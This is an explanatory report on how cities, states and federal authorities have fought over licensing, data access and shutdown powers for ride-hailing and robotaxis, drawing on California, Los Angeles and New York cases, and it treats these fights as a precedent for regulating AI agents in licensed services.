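# City battles over ride-hailing and robotaxis as a precedent for regulating AI agents

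## Taxi licences, levels of government and preemption

A taxi ride is a regulated service, which a business may sell only with a government licence or permit. In the United States, that licence has usually come from a city. Around 2010, companies such as Uber and Lyft began to offer ride-hailing, in which passengers use an app to order paid rides from drivers using their own cars. They often opened in a city without asking its regulators first, arguing that taxi rules did not cover them. Cities, states and national governments have argued ever since over who may admit such companies, set terms for them, see their records or stop them. Robotaxis, which are driven by software with no human driver on board, have reopened the argument. It now extends to AI systems that do other licensed work, such as prescribing medicine.

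### Why cities license taxis

American cities tightened their taxi rules mostly in the 1920s and during the Great Depression. The National Academies' *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016), a committee study of app-based transport, attributes the changes to unemployed workers becoming taxi drivers in far greater numbers than the trade could support. Some carried no insurance, some overcharged, and some fought each other at the kerb over passengers. New York, Chicago, Boston and several Canadian cities stopped issuing licences and waited for drivers to leave. The committee thinks far-reaching taxi regulation generally grew out of particular local troubles rather than economic theory, which helps to explain why it differs so much between cities.

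Safety is the least disputed purpose of taxi licensing. Regulators check drivers' backgrounds, inspect vehicles and require insurance, and even campaigners for taxi deregulation in the 1970s left those duties with government. Cities also set fares, so that passengers know roughly what a trip will cost and drivers and owners earn a reasonable return. They commonly require taxis to serve every district, because cabs otherwise gather at airports, hotels and business centres. Busy routes then subsidise less busy ones. Chicago required every cab to make a set number of trips in certain zones, and Los Angeles held its taxi companies to response-time standards. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) adds worker protection as another purpose.

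Congestion is an older reason, and the evidence on it is unsettled. England's limits on cab numbers appear to date from the 1630s, when the main aim was to keep the streets clear. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which estimates of ride-hailing's effect on travel times range from a 4.5% reduction to a 29% increase, with an average close to zero.

Cities pursue these aims with three main tools. The first is a cap on the number of vehicles. New York, Chicago and Boston issue a fixed number of medallions, each a transferable permit to operate one taxi that may pick up passengers on the street. Because owners could sell them, medallions became valuable property. The second is a permit with conditions. Los Angeles awards taxi franchises by competitive bidding for a term of years, and each franchise specifies how many cabs the company may run. The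 third is a data-sharing mandate, which requires operators to hand over records of their trips or operations so that officials can check whether they are keeping to their terms.

Whether a cap on cabs helps seems to depend on how passengers find them. Nineteen American cities loosened their entry rules between 1965 and 1983, while some economists were predicting lower fares and new kinds of service. The main result was more owner-drivers queuing at airports and large hotels. Each driver waited longer between trips and earned less, and some made up the difference by overcharging or avoiding short rides. In Atlanta the number of cabs doubled while service to minority neighbourhoods fell. Of 18 cities that removed their limits, 14 later restored some, at the airport or everywhere.

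Schaller Consulting compared 43 American and Canadian communities. It found that cab stands and street hailing attract too many cabs, of worsening quality, if the number of cabs is not limited, but that passengers who order by telephone often find too few cabs if it is. (Bruce Schaller also sat on the National Academies committee and wrote the paper behind its account of taxi rules, so that account and this comparison are not independent.) Ride-hailing is much more like ordering a cab by telephone. The taxi record therefore gives cities good grounds for controlling who queues at the airport, but rather poor grounds for capping the number of cars an app can summon, unless the reason is congestion.

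Some cities capped ride-hailing. Seattle at first allowed each company 150 drivers on the road at a time, then repealed the limit within months. Most American regulators instead wrote separate, lighter rules for ride-hailing companies under a new legal category, the transportation network company (TNC). Wyman objects that this leaves two sets of rules for one business, since the same car could take passengers who hail it on the street, phone for it or use an app.

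### Cities, states and the federal government

Their legal position kept cities from writing most of those new rules. The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states and does not mention cities. In the late nineteenth century John F. Dillon, chief justice of Iowa's supreme court, set out a rule that state courts widely adopted. Under it, a city has only the powers that the legislature expressly grants, those necessarily implied by the grant, and those indispensable to the city's purposes. Courts resolve any doubt about whether a city has a power against the city.

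Reformers have responded with home rule, which gives cities wider authority of their own, usually through provisions in a state's constitution. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, distinguishes two forms. In the older form, which Missouri was the first to adopt, in 1875, a city governs its "municipal affairs" and the state may not interfere with them. However, judges decide what counts as municipal, and they have often defined it narrowly. In the newer form, which is now more common, a city may legislate about as widely as the state can, but the legislature may override any of its laws. A council in such a state can license ride-hailing without the state's permission, but it has little defence if the legislature overturns the licence. Seventeen states later added constitutional protections for local power, mostly instructions to judges on how to interpret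 it. The chapter finds these ill-suited to cases where a legislature writes its override into a statute.

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides or forbids the rules of a lower one. By May 2017, 37 states had preempted some or all local ride-hailing rules, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017). Congress can preempt both state and city rules because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides federal preemption into express and implied.

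Preemption is express when a statute contains a clause that displaces other governments' rules. New York City encountered such a clause in the years just before ride-hailing. In December 2007 the city ordered that new taxis achieve 25 miles per gallon, rising to 30 for cabs entering service from October 2009. A federal court blocked the order because federal fuel-economy law forbids any state or local rule "related to fuel economy standards". The city then changed the maximum amount that taxi owners could charge drivers to lease a cab for a shift, raising it by $3 for hybrids and cutting it, in stages, by $12 for the standard Ford Crown Victoria. In *Metropolitan Taxicab Board of Trade v. City of New York* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld an injunction against the cuts as well. The judges saw no need to decide whether the cuts amounted to a mandate, because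 a rule that depended on whether a car was a hybrid was a rule about fuel economy. The outcome depended largely on the words "related to", which is why lobbyists and city lawyers fight over such phrases.

Preemption is implied when a court infers it from a statute's structure and purpose. Congress may have regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for other rules, or a local rule may make compliance with federal law impossible or obstruct what Congress was trying to do. One such case began in Los Angeles in February 1981, when drivers struck against the city's largest taxi company, which ran about 400 cabs, while the city council was considering whether to renew its franchise. Council members made it known that renewal depended on a settlement. The two sides did not settle, and the franchise lapsed. In *Golden State Transit Corp. v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the U.S. Supreme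 Court ruled against the city. It reasoned that Congress had meant to leave strikes and lockouts to employers and unions, so a city could not use its power to award taxi franchises to impose a settlement deadline on them.

A higher government's law can also set a floor, which lower governments may go beyond, or a ceiling, which they may not. In early 2017 Texas's state law on ride-hailing dealt only with insurance, so it worked as a floor, and Houston could add fingerprint checks on drivers. Colorado's 2014 law was a ceiling because it ruled out any future city or county regulation. Mobility Lab's *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018) describes it as the first statewide statute to authorise ride-hailing companies. People who write about AI law now disagree about the same choice. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed a moratorium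 on state AI laws, wants Congress to set a federal floor.

The usual argument for a ceiling on local rules is uniformity, so that drivers don't face different rules when they cross a city boundary and companies don't need a separate compliance plan for each town. Supporters of broad federal preemption add that national agencies have more expertise, while opponents value local experiments and officials whom voters can reach. The uniformity argument has little support in the case of ride-hailing. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute found it unclear whether local rules had slowed the companies' national growth. Mobility Lab, which is run by a county government with its own authority at stake, goes further and argues that city rules often serve the public better.

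### AI agents in a regulated service

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that an agent works with limited human oversight. An agent operates in a regulated service when it itself takes actions that a person or business would need a licence to perform for pay. Software that issues a prescription meets this definition, but software that reminds a doctor of a patient's allergies does not.

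A robotaxi also counts as an AI agent. The passenger supplies a destination, and the software picks the route, judges the gaps in traffic and chooses where to stop. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term for systems that take a task in ordinary language and let a language model choose the steps, which would probably exclude many robotaxis. But a licensing authority has little reason to care what kind of model makes the decisions, only that no licensed person does. The wider usage is also older. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) counts autonomous vehicles among the agents that AI researchers have long studied, and suggests that rules for other agents could draw on the scale of autonomy levels used in vehicle regulation.

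Robotaxis are an imperfect precedent for AI agents. A robotaxi does one job, in public, where police and neighbours can watch it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) expects general-purpose agents to be especially unpredictable and hard to control with ordinary contracts. *Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares autonomous vehicles with AI agents, notes that engineers design today's vehicles to drive defensively. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an agent that moves money. Such an agent also takes up no road space, so a city loses its most local argument for regulating it.

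Much of taxi regulation examines the driver. When software replaces the driver, there are no fingerprints or criminal record to check, so the authority has to examine something else, perhaps the company, the vehicle or a particular version of the software. But the company may not be the right target. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation assumes the regulated firm knows and controls what it does, whereas with agents much of that knowledge and control lies with others in the supply chain. A taxi firm that buys its driving software from a supplier, for example, might be unable to explain why one of its cars turned left. Reed and colleagues also expect supervision after the fact to stop working as a way to manage risk.

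*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, similarly notes that the person who deploys an agent may neither know nor intend what it will do. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that health care law assumes licensed professionals and institutions make the decisions and answer for the errors. Calling an AI system an "agent" does not settle who is responsible for it. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), legal scholars appear to agree that these systems are not agents in the common-law sense, in which one person acts on another's behalf.

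Two papers propose replacements for the personal licence. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests credentials that certify one AI-assisted workflow instead of a whole practitioner, credentials that make the holder strictly liable for every AI output they sign, and audits of the workflow itself. *An Economy of AI Agents* proposes a "digital analog of occupational licensing", with special training for agents that work in law or finance, and perhaps a rule that they act only on approved platforms. It leaves open how a government would run such a scheme.

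### Entry, conditions, data and shutdown

Control over a regulated service consists of four powers, and one government need not hold them all.

- Entry is the power to decide whether an operator may start, and on what scale.
- Conditions are the terms it must then meet, such as insurance, fares, driver checks or service to every district.
- Data is the power to demand records of what the operator does.
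- Shutdown is the power to suspend the operator or put it out of business.

Alabama divides power over ride-hailing oddly between the state and its cities. Under a 2018 state law, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Preemption Map Data*, cities may not license or tax ride-hailing companies or set their rates, but they may ban rides that start within the city. This gives cities crude control over entry and almost no say over operating conditions. When a state takes over regulation, it often requires little data sharing. Mobility Lab reported in 2018 that only six states had extensive data-sharing rules, and that most others let officials see records only after a complaint or in a sample audit.

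A data-sharing mandate also does little if the government cannot punish a refusal. When Uber declined to give New York City the date, time and pickup place of each trip, the city suspended five of the company's six dispatch bases in January 2015. Uber moved its dispatching to the sixth and continued with little interruption, but it handed over the records a month later. The threat of losing the last base may have mattered more than the loss of the other five. The power to shut a company down matters even more with robotaxis, because suspending a company's permit can stop its whole fleet, while revoking a driver's licence removes only one driver.

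This section uses eight disputes to examine which level of government ends up controlling entry, conditions, data and shutdown. Four concern ride-hailing with human drivers, in California, New York City, Austin and London. Two concern robotaxis, first in California and then in Texas, Tennessee, New York and Minneapolis. The last two concern AI more directly. One is over state decisions on AI that prescribes and treats, and the other is over attempts in Congress to write one national rule for driverless cars and for AI. In each dispute, a government used, lost or tried to take at least one of the four powers, and a bill, statute, permit decision or court ruling records the attempt. London is included because American preemption law does not apply there, which helps separate the effects of that law from the effects of the business itself.

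The ride-hailing disputes bear on AI agents only by analogy, since a person was still driving, but they bear more closely on robotaxis. Hall expects the rules that governments wrote for human-driven ride-hailing to shape those for autonomous fleets, and thinks entrenched interests will make them hard to change later. The eight cases lean towards open conflict because quiet agreements seldom produce a lawsuit or a statute. In January 2015, for example, while New York was suspending Uber's bases, the company agreed to give Boston quarterly reports on its trips. The cases are therefore better evidence of who wins conflicts between governments and companies than of how often those conflicts happen.

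## California: the state takes over ride-hailing and its trip data

Uber opened in San Francisco around 2010 as UberCab, an app that summoned town cars and limousines. City and state regulators both ordered it to stop, but it dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Both were involved because California law has cities and counties regulate taxis, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), a state agency, regulates limousines and other "charter-party carriers". These carriers may take only passengers who have booked in advance.

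A harder problem arose when Lyft, SideCar and Uber's cheaper service, UberX, began sending people who drove their own cars. According to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), its enforcement staff sent Uber, Lyft and SideCar cease-and-desist letters and $20,000 citations for operating without authority. On 20 December 2012 the agency began writing rules. In 2013, before it had finished, its staff signed settlements that let all three companies keep operating and ensured that each carried at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident. California's taxi trade association complained that the settlements approved a lighter set of rules in advance, while the CPUC called them "a first step toward regulation".

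### How the state claimed jurisdiction

Uber argued that the CPUC had no authority over it because it sold software. It cited the federal Telecommunications Act of 1996, which treats information services differently from telecommunications, and a recent California statute that kept the CPUC out of internet-based services. It also argued that Google had not become an electricity company by releasing PowerMeter, a tool that showed households their power use. The CPUC replied that Google took no money from PowerMeter's users, whereas Uber collected each fare and passed it to the driver after deducting its share. The agency said it was regulating a transport service, not the app. A company whose AI agent did licensed work could make the same argument, and a regulator could respond by asking who takes the customer's money.

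Lyft and SideCar argued instead that passengers' payments were voluntary. The CPUC rejected this defence, citing its own 1965 ruling about a skating-arena owner who wanted to drive customers to his rink. It had held then that even a free ride counts as transport "for compensation" if the business offering it benefits.

For cities, the most important legal question was whether these rides were "prearranged". If booking by app was more like hailing a cab on the street, the services would look like taxis, which cities regulated. California law did not define the word. Washington State required at least 15 minutes between booking and pickup, and an international association of transport regulators had proposed 30. Either rule would have made the apps useless to someone who wanted a car immediately. The CPUC declined to set a minimum, reasoning that passengers prearranged a ride by downloading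 the app, accepting its terms and entering a location before a car came.

San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency, which regulates the city's taxis, argued that Lyft and SideCar met the definition of charter-party carriers and so fell under the state. But it opposed creating a new category with lighter rules for them. The city's lawyers said California already had a local system for taxis and a state system for charter carriers, and nothing justified holding the newcomers to lower standards than other charter carriers. The CPUC disagreed and used its general powers to create the TNC category as a new kind of charter-party carrier. It had done something similar in 1997 for companies that specialised in driving infants and children.

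A state agency settled which level of government would control ride-hailing in California by interpreting a statute it already administered. No city council or state legislature voted on the question, and no court had to rule. Other states that took control mostly did so by passing preemption laws.

### What a permit required, and what San Francisco lost

The company held the permit, and its drivers needed none of their own. To keep it, a company had to:

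- carry at least $1 million of liability insurance for each incident, whatever the driver's own policy covered;
- check each driver's criminal record and reject anyone convicted in the past seven years of offences including drunk driving, fraud, theft and violence;
- check driving records before a driver started and every three months afterwards;
- train drivers, and suspend a driver promptly if a passenger reported drink or drugs;
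- put each car through a 19-point inspection before its first trip and once a year after that;
- show passengers a picture of the driver and of the car with its number plate;
- refuse street hails, and stay away from airports that had not authorised the service;
- pay the CPUC a third of one percent of its California revenue; and
- file annual reports on its trips, drivers and accidents.

The insurance rule addressed the risk that a passenger hurt in a private car would have nobody to claim from. A group representing six of the largest American car insurers had told the CPUC that personal policies normally exclude vehicles carrying passengers for a charge. The new minimum was higher than the $750,000 that California required of small limousines, and it matched what San Francisco required of taxis. The CPUC cited the matching minimum, along with the background checks and training, as evidence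 that its rules resembled the city's.

The TNC rules only partly resembled those for taxis and limousines. San Francisco's agency had listed drug testing, limits on a vehicle's age and mileage, and transparent pricing among the protections for taxi and limousine passengers in California. The TNC rules replaced drug tests with suspension after a complaint, set no fares or age limit for cars, and let companies inspect their drivers' cars themselves. They also didn't cap the number of vehicles, although one stated purpose of the statute the CPUC relied on is to avoid "unnecessary congestion". The CPUC put congestion on the agenda for a workshop a year later.

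San Francisco therefore could not limit the number of ride-hailing cars on its streets or set their fares, and it had no permit to revoke if it wanted to shut a company down. Companies still needed the airport authority's consent to operate at the airport, and city officials could ask drivers for an electronic record proving that a ride was prearranged. The CPUC declined to decide whether drivers were employees or contractors, a question that California voters took up in 2020 with Proposition 22.

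In July, Uber had welcomed the draft rules in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) because they left its original town-car business unchanged and offered UberX a legal footing. Taxi owners were less happy, and Hansu Kim, president of DeSoto Cab in San Francisco, told the commissioners that ride-hailing was a commercial business backed by venture capital and should follow commercial vehicle rules, according to the Associated Press' *California adopts car-sharing service regulations* (2013). Although the main decision had gone against them, Los Angeles and other cities kept opposing the companies after the vote, as socalTECH's *California Public Utilities Commissions Approves Rules For Lyft, SideCar, Uber* (2013) reported.

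### The reports that cities could not read

The state also took the fourth power, data. Each year, the CPUC required companies to list every ride that passengers had requested, with the date, time and zip code, and whether a driver accepted. For completed rides, companies also had to give the zip codes where the trip began and ended, the miles travelled and the amount paid. A taxi company had warned that app drivers would avoid poor neighbourhoods, and comparing refusals by zip code is one way to detect that. The companies also had to report accidents and their cost, complaints about drunk or drugged drivers, and the hours and miles that drivers worked. A corporate officer had to sign each report under penalty of perjury.

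Footnote 42 of the decision allowed companies to file these reports confidentially. The CPUC explained in 2020 that it had accepted the companies' claim that publication might expose sensitive information and put them at an unfair disadvantage. As a result, the CPUC held the only detailed account of ride-hailing's effects on San Francisco's streets, and the city could not see it.

Even the CPUC struggled to get the records. ITPro's *Uber fined for not giving data on California taxis* reported a $7.3 million fine for failing to supply details of ride requests. In January 2016 the agency went further. Its *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) found the Uber subsidiary that held the permit in contempt and concluded that the agency should suspend its licence. The CPUC could threaten to stop the service, as New York City did when it suspended Uber's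 dispatch bases. San Francisco lacked that power, so its city attorney subpoenaed Uber, and the dispute reached the California Court of Appeal (2019).

San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), which plans transport for the city, could not see Uber's and Lyft's trip records, so it relied on estimates in two studies, *TNCs Today* (2017) and *TNCs and Congestion* (2018). For the first, researchers at Northeastern University repeatedly collected the positions of nearby available cars that the Uber and Lyft apps show to anyone looking for a ride. A car that vanishes from the map in one district and reappears in another has probably carried a passenger between them. Observations like these across the whole city give an estimate of how many trips take place, where and when. The method is limited because a driver who logs off also vanishes from the map, and the map does not show the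 route a car took while it was occupied.

The second study estimated how much of the congestion San Francisco had gained since 2010 came from ride-hailing. The authority used a traffic model to estimate how conditions would have changed with growth in jobs and population alone, then compared that with what had happened. It attributed a large share of the extra congestion to ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft thought the study attributed to them traffic that had other causes. The estimate depends heavily on how well the model separates the effect of ride-hailing from that of the boom in the same years. Other cities may not have had the same experience, since the pooled analysis that Hall cites found an average near zero. The trip records that could have tested part of the estimate stayed confidential while the companies disputed it.

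### The 2020 reversal and what followed

In October 2019 the CPUC announced that it would reconsider keeping the reports secret, according to its *Response to Assemblymember Gonzalez* (2020). In January 2020 the San Francisco Public Press investigation *Ride-Hailing's Dark Data* found that the agency had withheld the companies' annual safety reports from the public for six years.

In March 2020 the agency removed footnote 42. The CPUC's *Decision on Data Confidentiality Issues Track 3* (2020) gave three reasons. First, Uber and Lyft faced little competition. Seventeen companies held TNC permits, but these two had provided more than a billion rides since 2014, over 99.9% of the market, while the other fifteen had provided slightly more than a million between them. Neither Uber nor Lyft had named a rival that could use the data against it. Second, the CPUC had since 2018 required any company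 claiming confidentiality to justify the claim in detail. Third, cities had shown why they needed the records.

Los Angeles's transportation department said it needed trip data to manage its own kerb space and to tell whether operators were obeying the law. San Francisco's agencies wanted to know whether ride-hailing was drawing passengers away from buses and trains. Uber objected that the CPUC had exclusive authority over ride-hailing, so a city's interest in the records was not a legitimate regulatory purpose. The CPUC answered that even if it had exclusive authority, it could still share information with another government. This seems right, and it matters well beyond taxis. A state can take over the licensing of a service and still share its records with local officials, but California had chosen to withhold them.

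From then on, a company that wanted to keep part of a report confidential had to file a motion 90 days before the report was due, identify each field, name the competitors it feared and explain the harm. The CPUC said a private economic interest would not be enough to outweigh the public's interest in disclosure. Lyft did not oppose dropping the footnote for future reports, but it objected to the procedure.

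The procedure led to years of motions. In December 2020 a CPUC administrative law judge let the companies hide exact coordinates but not census blocks, which are much smaller than zip codes. Lyft appealed and lost in 2022. In February 2022 SFCTA asked for the 2020 reports and received heavily redacted copies. When the CPUC published the 2021 reports in October 2022, they too were missing material it had already ruled public. Of the four reports that Uber and Lyft filed for those two years, only Uber's for 2020 met the CPUC's requirements. In March 2024 the CPUC's *TNC Data Portal* still described the public reports as lacking whatever the companies claimed as trade secrets.

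When San Francisco did get records, a city study criticised their quality, San Francisco Public Press reported. The CPUC replied that its staff were working with the companies to correct many of the problems. Uber and Lyft said that they had complied with the agency's requests and questioned the study's overall conclusions. In reporting accidents, Uber used seven codes for the type of collision, while Lyft used five for the severity of the damage, so the two sets of records could not be added together. The CPUC had required the reports for years without requiring the companies to describe the same event in the same way, and it could have found the mismatch sooner if more people had been able to read them.

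In August 2025 the CPUC's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* ordered the companies to publish most of their trip data for 2021 to 2024, with times rounded to the nearest half-hour and locations given by zip code. This was a partial victory for San Francisco. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority* (2025), filed while the decision was still a draft, had objected that zip codes were too coarse. San Francisco has only 32 of them, and the largest covers nearly five square miles. At least 19 in the Bay Area cross a county line, so even counting trips by county is difficult. The authority said it needed census blocks or something close to them to estimate which roads the cars use.

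Lyft asked for a rehearing, and in October 2025 the CPUC suspended the order for reports from 2021 onwards while it considered the request. The companies still had to submit the older reports, and the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Clarifying Transportation Network Companies' Compliance Duties* (2026) gave them until 31 March 2026 to submit those for 2014 to 2020.

Lyft then won its rehearing, on limited grounds. The 2025 decision had accepted that trip data was a trade secret, although the agency's view in 2020 was that Uber and Lyft had no rival to hide it from. The decision still ordered publication, because the public interest in disclosure was greater. In its *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* (2026), issued in July, the CPUC conceded that this was the wrong test. Once a record qualifies as a trade secret, California's Evidence Code allows disclosure only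 where secrecy would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice", and whoever wants the record must show specifically why it is necessary. A city's wish to plan its bus routes better may not meet that standard. The CPUC also agreed to reconsider whether the trips raise a protected privacy interest and, if so, whether rounding the times protects it well enough. Almost twelve years after the first reports, cities still do not know how much of the recent data they will see.

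### Los Angeles and the scooter feed

Los Angeles had no more power over ride-hailing than San Francisco, and it had joined the same proceeding to ask for the same records. But it could set its own terms for electric scooters. Rental scooters began to appear on Californian pavements in late 2017, according to *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)*, a page by the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group that took the riders' side in the later lawsuit. Complaints about clutter soon followed. In 2018 the city's transportation department set up a pilot programme that required companies to get a permit to rent out scooters and to meet its rules on insurance, indemnity and fees, according to Gonzalez (2023), *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Dep't of Transp*. Companies also had to share live location data for every device.

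Companies send the data directly to the city's computers in a common format, the Mobility Data Specification (MDS). Each record gives a trip's start and end points, times and route, in or near real time, but does not identify the rider. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the department uses the feed for traffic management. The data is far more detailed than what San Francisco had. San Francisco was inferring ride-hailing trips from cars that disappeared from a map, while Los Angeles received the actual path of every scooter as a condition of doing business. Because operators had to use one format, Los Angeles also avoided incompatible records like Uber's and Lyft's accident reports.

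Los Angeles also enforced the condition, suspending the permit of Uber's scooter company, Jump, when it would not hand over live data on the city's terms. Uber presented its resistance as partly a matter of principle, arguing that the city was collecting more data than it needed to manage scooters. But the company had also spent years resisting disclosure of ride-hailing trips on commercial grounds, so it is hard to know how much weight to give its concern for riders.

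The privacy concern is serious whoever raises it. McBrien (2022), in *Los Angeles Residents' Location Privacy at Stake in Ninth Circuit Case*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned that trip records can show where people live, work, worship and get medical care. Removing names protects riders less than it seems to. A scooter trip that starts outside a small house every weekday morning and ends at the same office probably belongs to someone who lives in that house, and anyone with an address list can identify them.

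Justin Sanchez, who used scooters for work and leisure, sued the city. He accepted that the department did not collect riders' identities, but argued that it could work them out by combining the trip records with other information. He argued that collecting the records was therefore a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable government searches. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim in May 2022 in Judge Hurwitz's opinion, *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* (2022).

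The court held that Sanchez had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA's E-Scooter Location Collection Passes Constitutional Test* (2022). It applied the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party. Someone who rents a scooter knows that the company must track it, if only to charge for the ride and find the scooter afterwards. Sanchez relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court made an exception to that rule for the long-term location history of a suspect's mobile phone. The Ninth Circuit distinguished scooters because a phone goes nearly everywhere with its owner, whereas scooter records track a vehicle that many different people rent. In a passage quoted by GMSR, a law firm that filed a brief on the city's side, the court called the feed "far afield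 from the dragnet, continuous monitoring of an identified individual's movements".

The distinction is sound for a single scooter trip but weakens as the service becomes more personal. A person might rent a scooter once a month, but someone who takes a ride-hailing car to work, to the doctor and home every day leaves a record much closer to the phone location records in *Carpenter*. The ruling is therefore good authority for a city that wants anonymous trip records as a permit condition, but less useful to one that wants to identify riders or keep years of trip records.

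It also left open what a city may do with data it has lawfully collected. Los Angeles partly answered that question on 13 September 2022, when its council barred the transportation department from giving MDS data to law enforcement agencies, according to City News Service's *LA Council Bans Sharing of Mobility Service Data With Law Enforcement* (2022). By then the department was also using the system for bikes, taxis and buses, and could extend it to autonomous vehicles and drones, though in California the CPUC issues the permits for robotaxis to carry passengers. The ban came about four years after the pilot began, although the city could have written it into the first permits.

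## New York City: medallions, the cap on cars and the pay floor for drivers

New York City regulates ride-hailing, a power that San Francisco lost to the state. When Uber arrived in 2011, the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission already licensed both yellow taxis and car services booked in advance. It treated Uber as a car service, so the driver, the car and the dispatch base each need a city licence. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026), drivers must pass a background check and complete 24 hours of training. Almost 180,000 licensees now complete about a million trips a day.

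The state could have taken these powers away, but the ride-hailing law it passed in 2017 applied only to trips that begin outside the city and left the taxi commission's authority alone. Theall, in *Dear Ms. Councilwoman, "What Can You Do About Uber in the City?"*, uses New York as his example of flexible preemption and Texas as his example of a state that bars all municipal rules. Exempting the city made practical sense, since it had a working regulator and most of the state had no ride-hailing. But the legislature could end the exemption by passing another law.

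### How a medallion came to cost $1 million

The city issued only about 13,600 medallions. An owner could drive the cab, lease it to other drivers by the shift, sell the medallion or borrow against it. Because the number was fixed, growing demand for taxis raised the price of the permit instead of adding cabs.

Lending then pushed up medallion prices without a matching rise in what a cab could earn. Brian Rosenthal's 2019 investigation for the *New York Times* found that medallions rose from about $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders required little or no deposit, and borrowers paid mostly interest and had to refinance every few years. Higher prices gave owners more collateral to borrow against, and bigger loans let buyers bid more for the next medallion, but this could last only while prices kept rising.

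Drivers' later payments fit this account. They averaged $2,200 a month before the city arranged relief, according to the City of New York, and the Astoria Post put the average debt at $550,000. If both figures describe the same borrowers, a year's payments came to 4.8% of the debt, which would cover little more than the interest.

Medallions now sell for around $100,000, Nessen and Khalifeh reported in *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (2026). How much of the fall in price Uber caused is disputed. Rosenthal calculated that revenue per cab had fallen by about 10% since Uber arrived, while medallion values had fallen by 90%. But Charles Komanoff, a taxi analyst, told Streetsblog NYC (2019) that revenue had fallen by 36%.

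The gap between those estimates matters because a medallion's value depends on what is left after the costs of running the cab. If costs take 70 cents of every dollar in fares, a 10% fall in revenue cuts the remainder by a third, while a 36% fall leaves nothing. If Komanoff's figure is right, Uber alone could have destroyed the medallion's value.

Neither figure explains the rise, though. Prices kept climbing for about three years after Uber arrived, and they had already gone far beyond what drivers' incomes could justify. A crude way to divide the loss is to treat the 2002 price of $200,000 as a medallion's value without the lending boom. The fall from $1 million to $200,000 is then attributed to the lending, and the further fall to $100,000 to Uber, the pandemic and everything else. Adjusting for inflation would attribute more of the loss to competition, but lending would still account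 for most of it.

Competition better explains why prices have not recovered. Taxi trips grew by 16% in 2025 but reached only 57% of their 2019 level, according to budget testimony by the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026). Owners also had little hope of compensation in court. Theall notes that judges have held that medallion holders have no vested property interest in their licences.

### The 2021 debt relief

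In 2018, as medallion prices fell, at least eight drivers died by suicide, according to Khalifeh's *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (2026). The city first offered substantial help in 2021. Mayor Bill de Blasio's original $65 million plan gave each qualifying owner $20,000 towards a restructured loan and up to $9,000 towards monthly payments, according to New York Focus' *'I Don't See No Future'* (2024). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, the drivers' union, rejected it, largely because the city would not guarantee the loans. The city gave way after drivers held a 15-day hunger strike.

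Under the new agreement, Marblegate Asset Management, the largest medallion lender, would cut each eligible loan to $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of that and guarantee the remaining $170,000. The City of New York first announced terms of 5% interest over 20 years, with payments capped at $1,122 a month. It later gave the final terms as up to 7.3% over as long as 25 years, with a cap of $1,234. A borrower who pays for the full term at the higher rate would pay a total of about $370,000, compared with about $270,000 under the terms first announced.

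It was still a very large reduction for people who had owed as much as $750,000. The City of New York says the relief programme has led to more than $476 million in debt forgiveness since March 2021. But the city could not force lenders to take part, and in 2024 hundreds of drivers were still in debt because their lenders had refused. The guarantee also leaves taxpayers with a risk. A medallion is now worth well under $170,000, so if a borrower defaults early, the city must cover a loan that selling the medallion would not repay. Marblegate now owns more than 2,000 medallions, roughly one in seven.

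### The caps of 2015 and 2018

The medallion system limited yellow taxis but not car services, so Uber could add as many licensed cars as it could find drivers for. In the summer of 2015 Mayor de Blasio proposed limiting the large companies' growth to about 1% a year while the city studied congestion. Uber added a "De Blasio's Uber" option to its app, which showed 25-minute waits, and attacked the plan in a television advertisement. The mayor dropped the plan on 22 July, within a week of the feature's launch. A city study published the following January attributed slower traffic mainly to deliveries, construction and population growth, and the proposal lapsed.

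*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes the same tactic across the United States. Customers and drivers are too dispersed to have much power, so Uber mobilised them in large numbers and spoke for them. Mobilising passengers was easy in New York in 2015 because they could readily see how a cap could hurt them, while its benefits to them were vague.

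On 8 August 2018 the city council passed a much stricter law, Local Law 147, which gave the taxi commission authority over the number of for-hire vehicle licences. The city stopped issuing new ones except for wheelchair-accessible cars. Over the previous three years, for-hire vehicles had increased from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, which made the congestion argument much harder to dismiss. The city had also begun to require drop-off as well as pickup records, so officials could count ride-hailing trips, which San Francisco had to estimate without such records.

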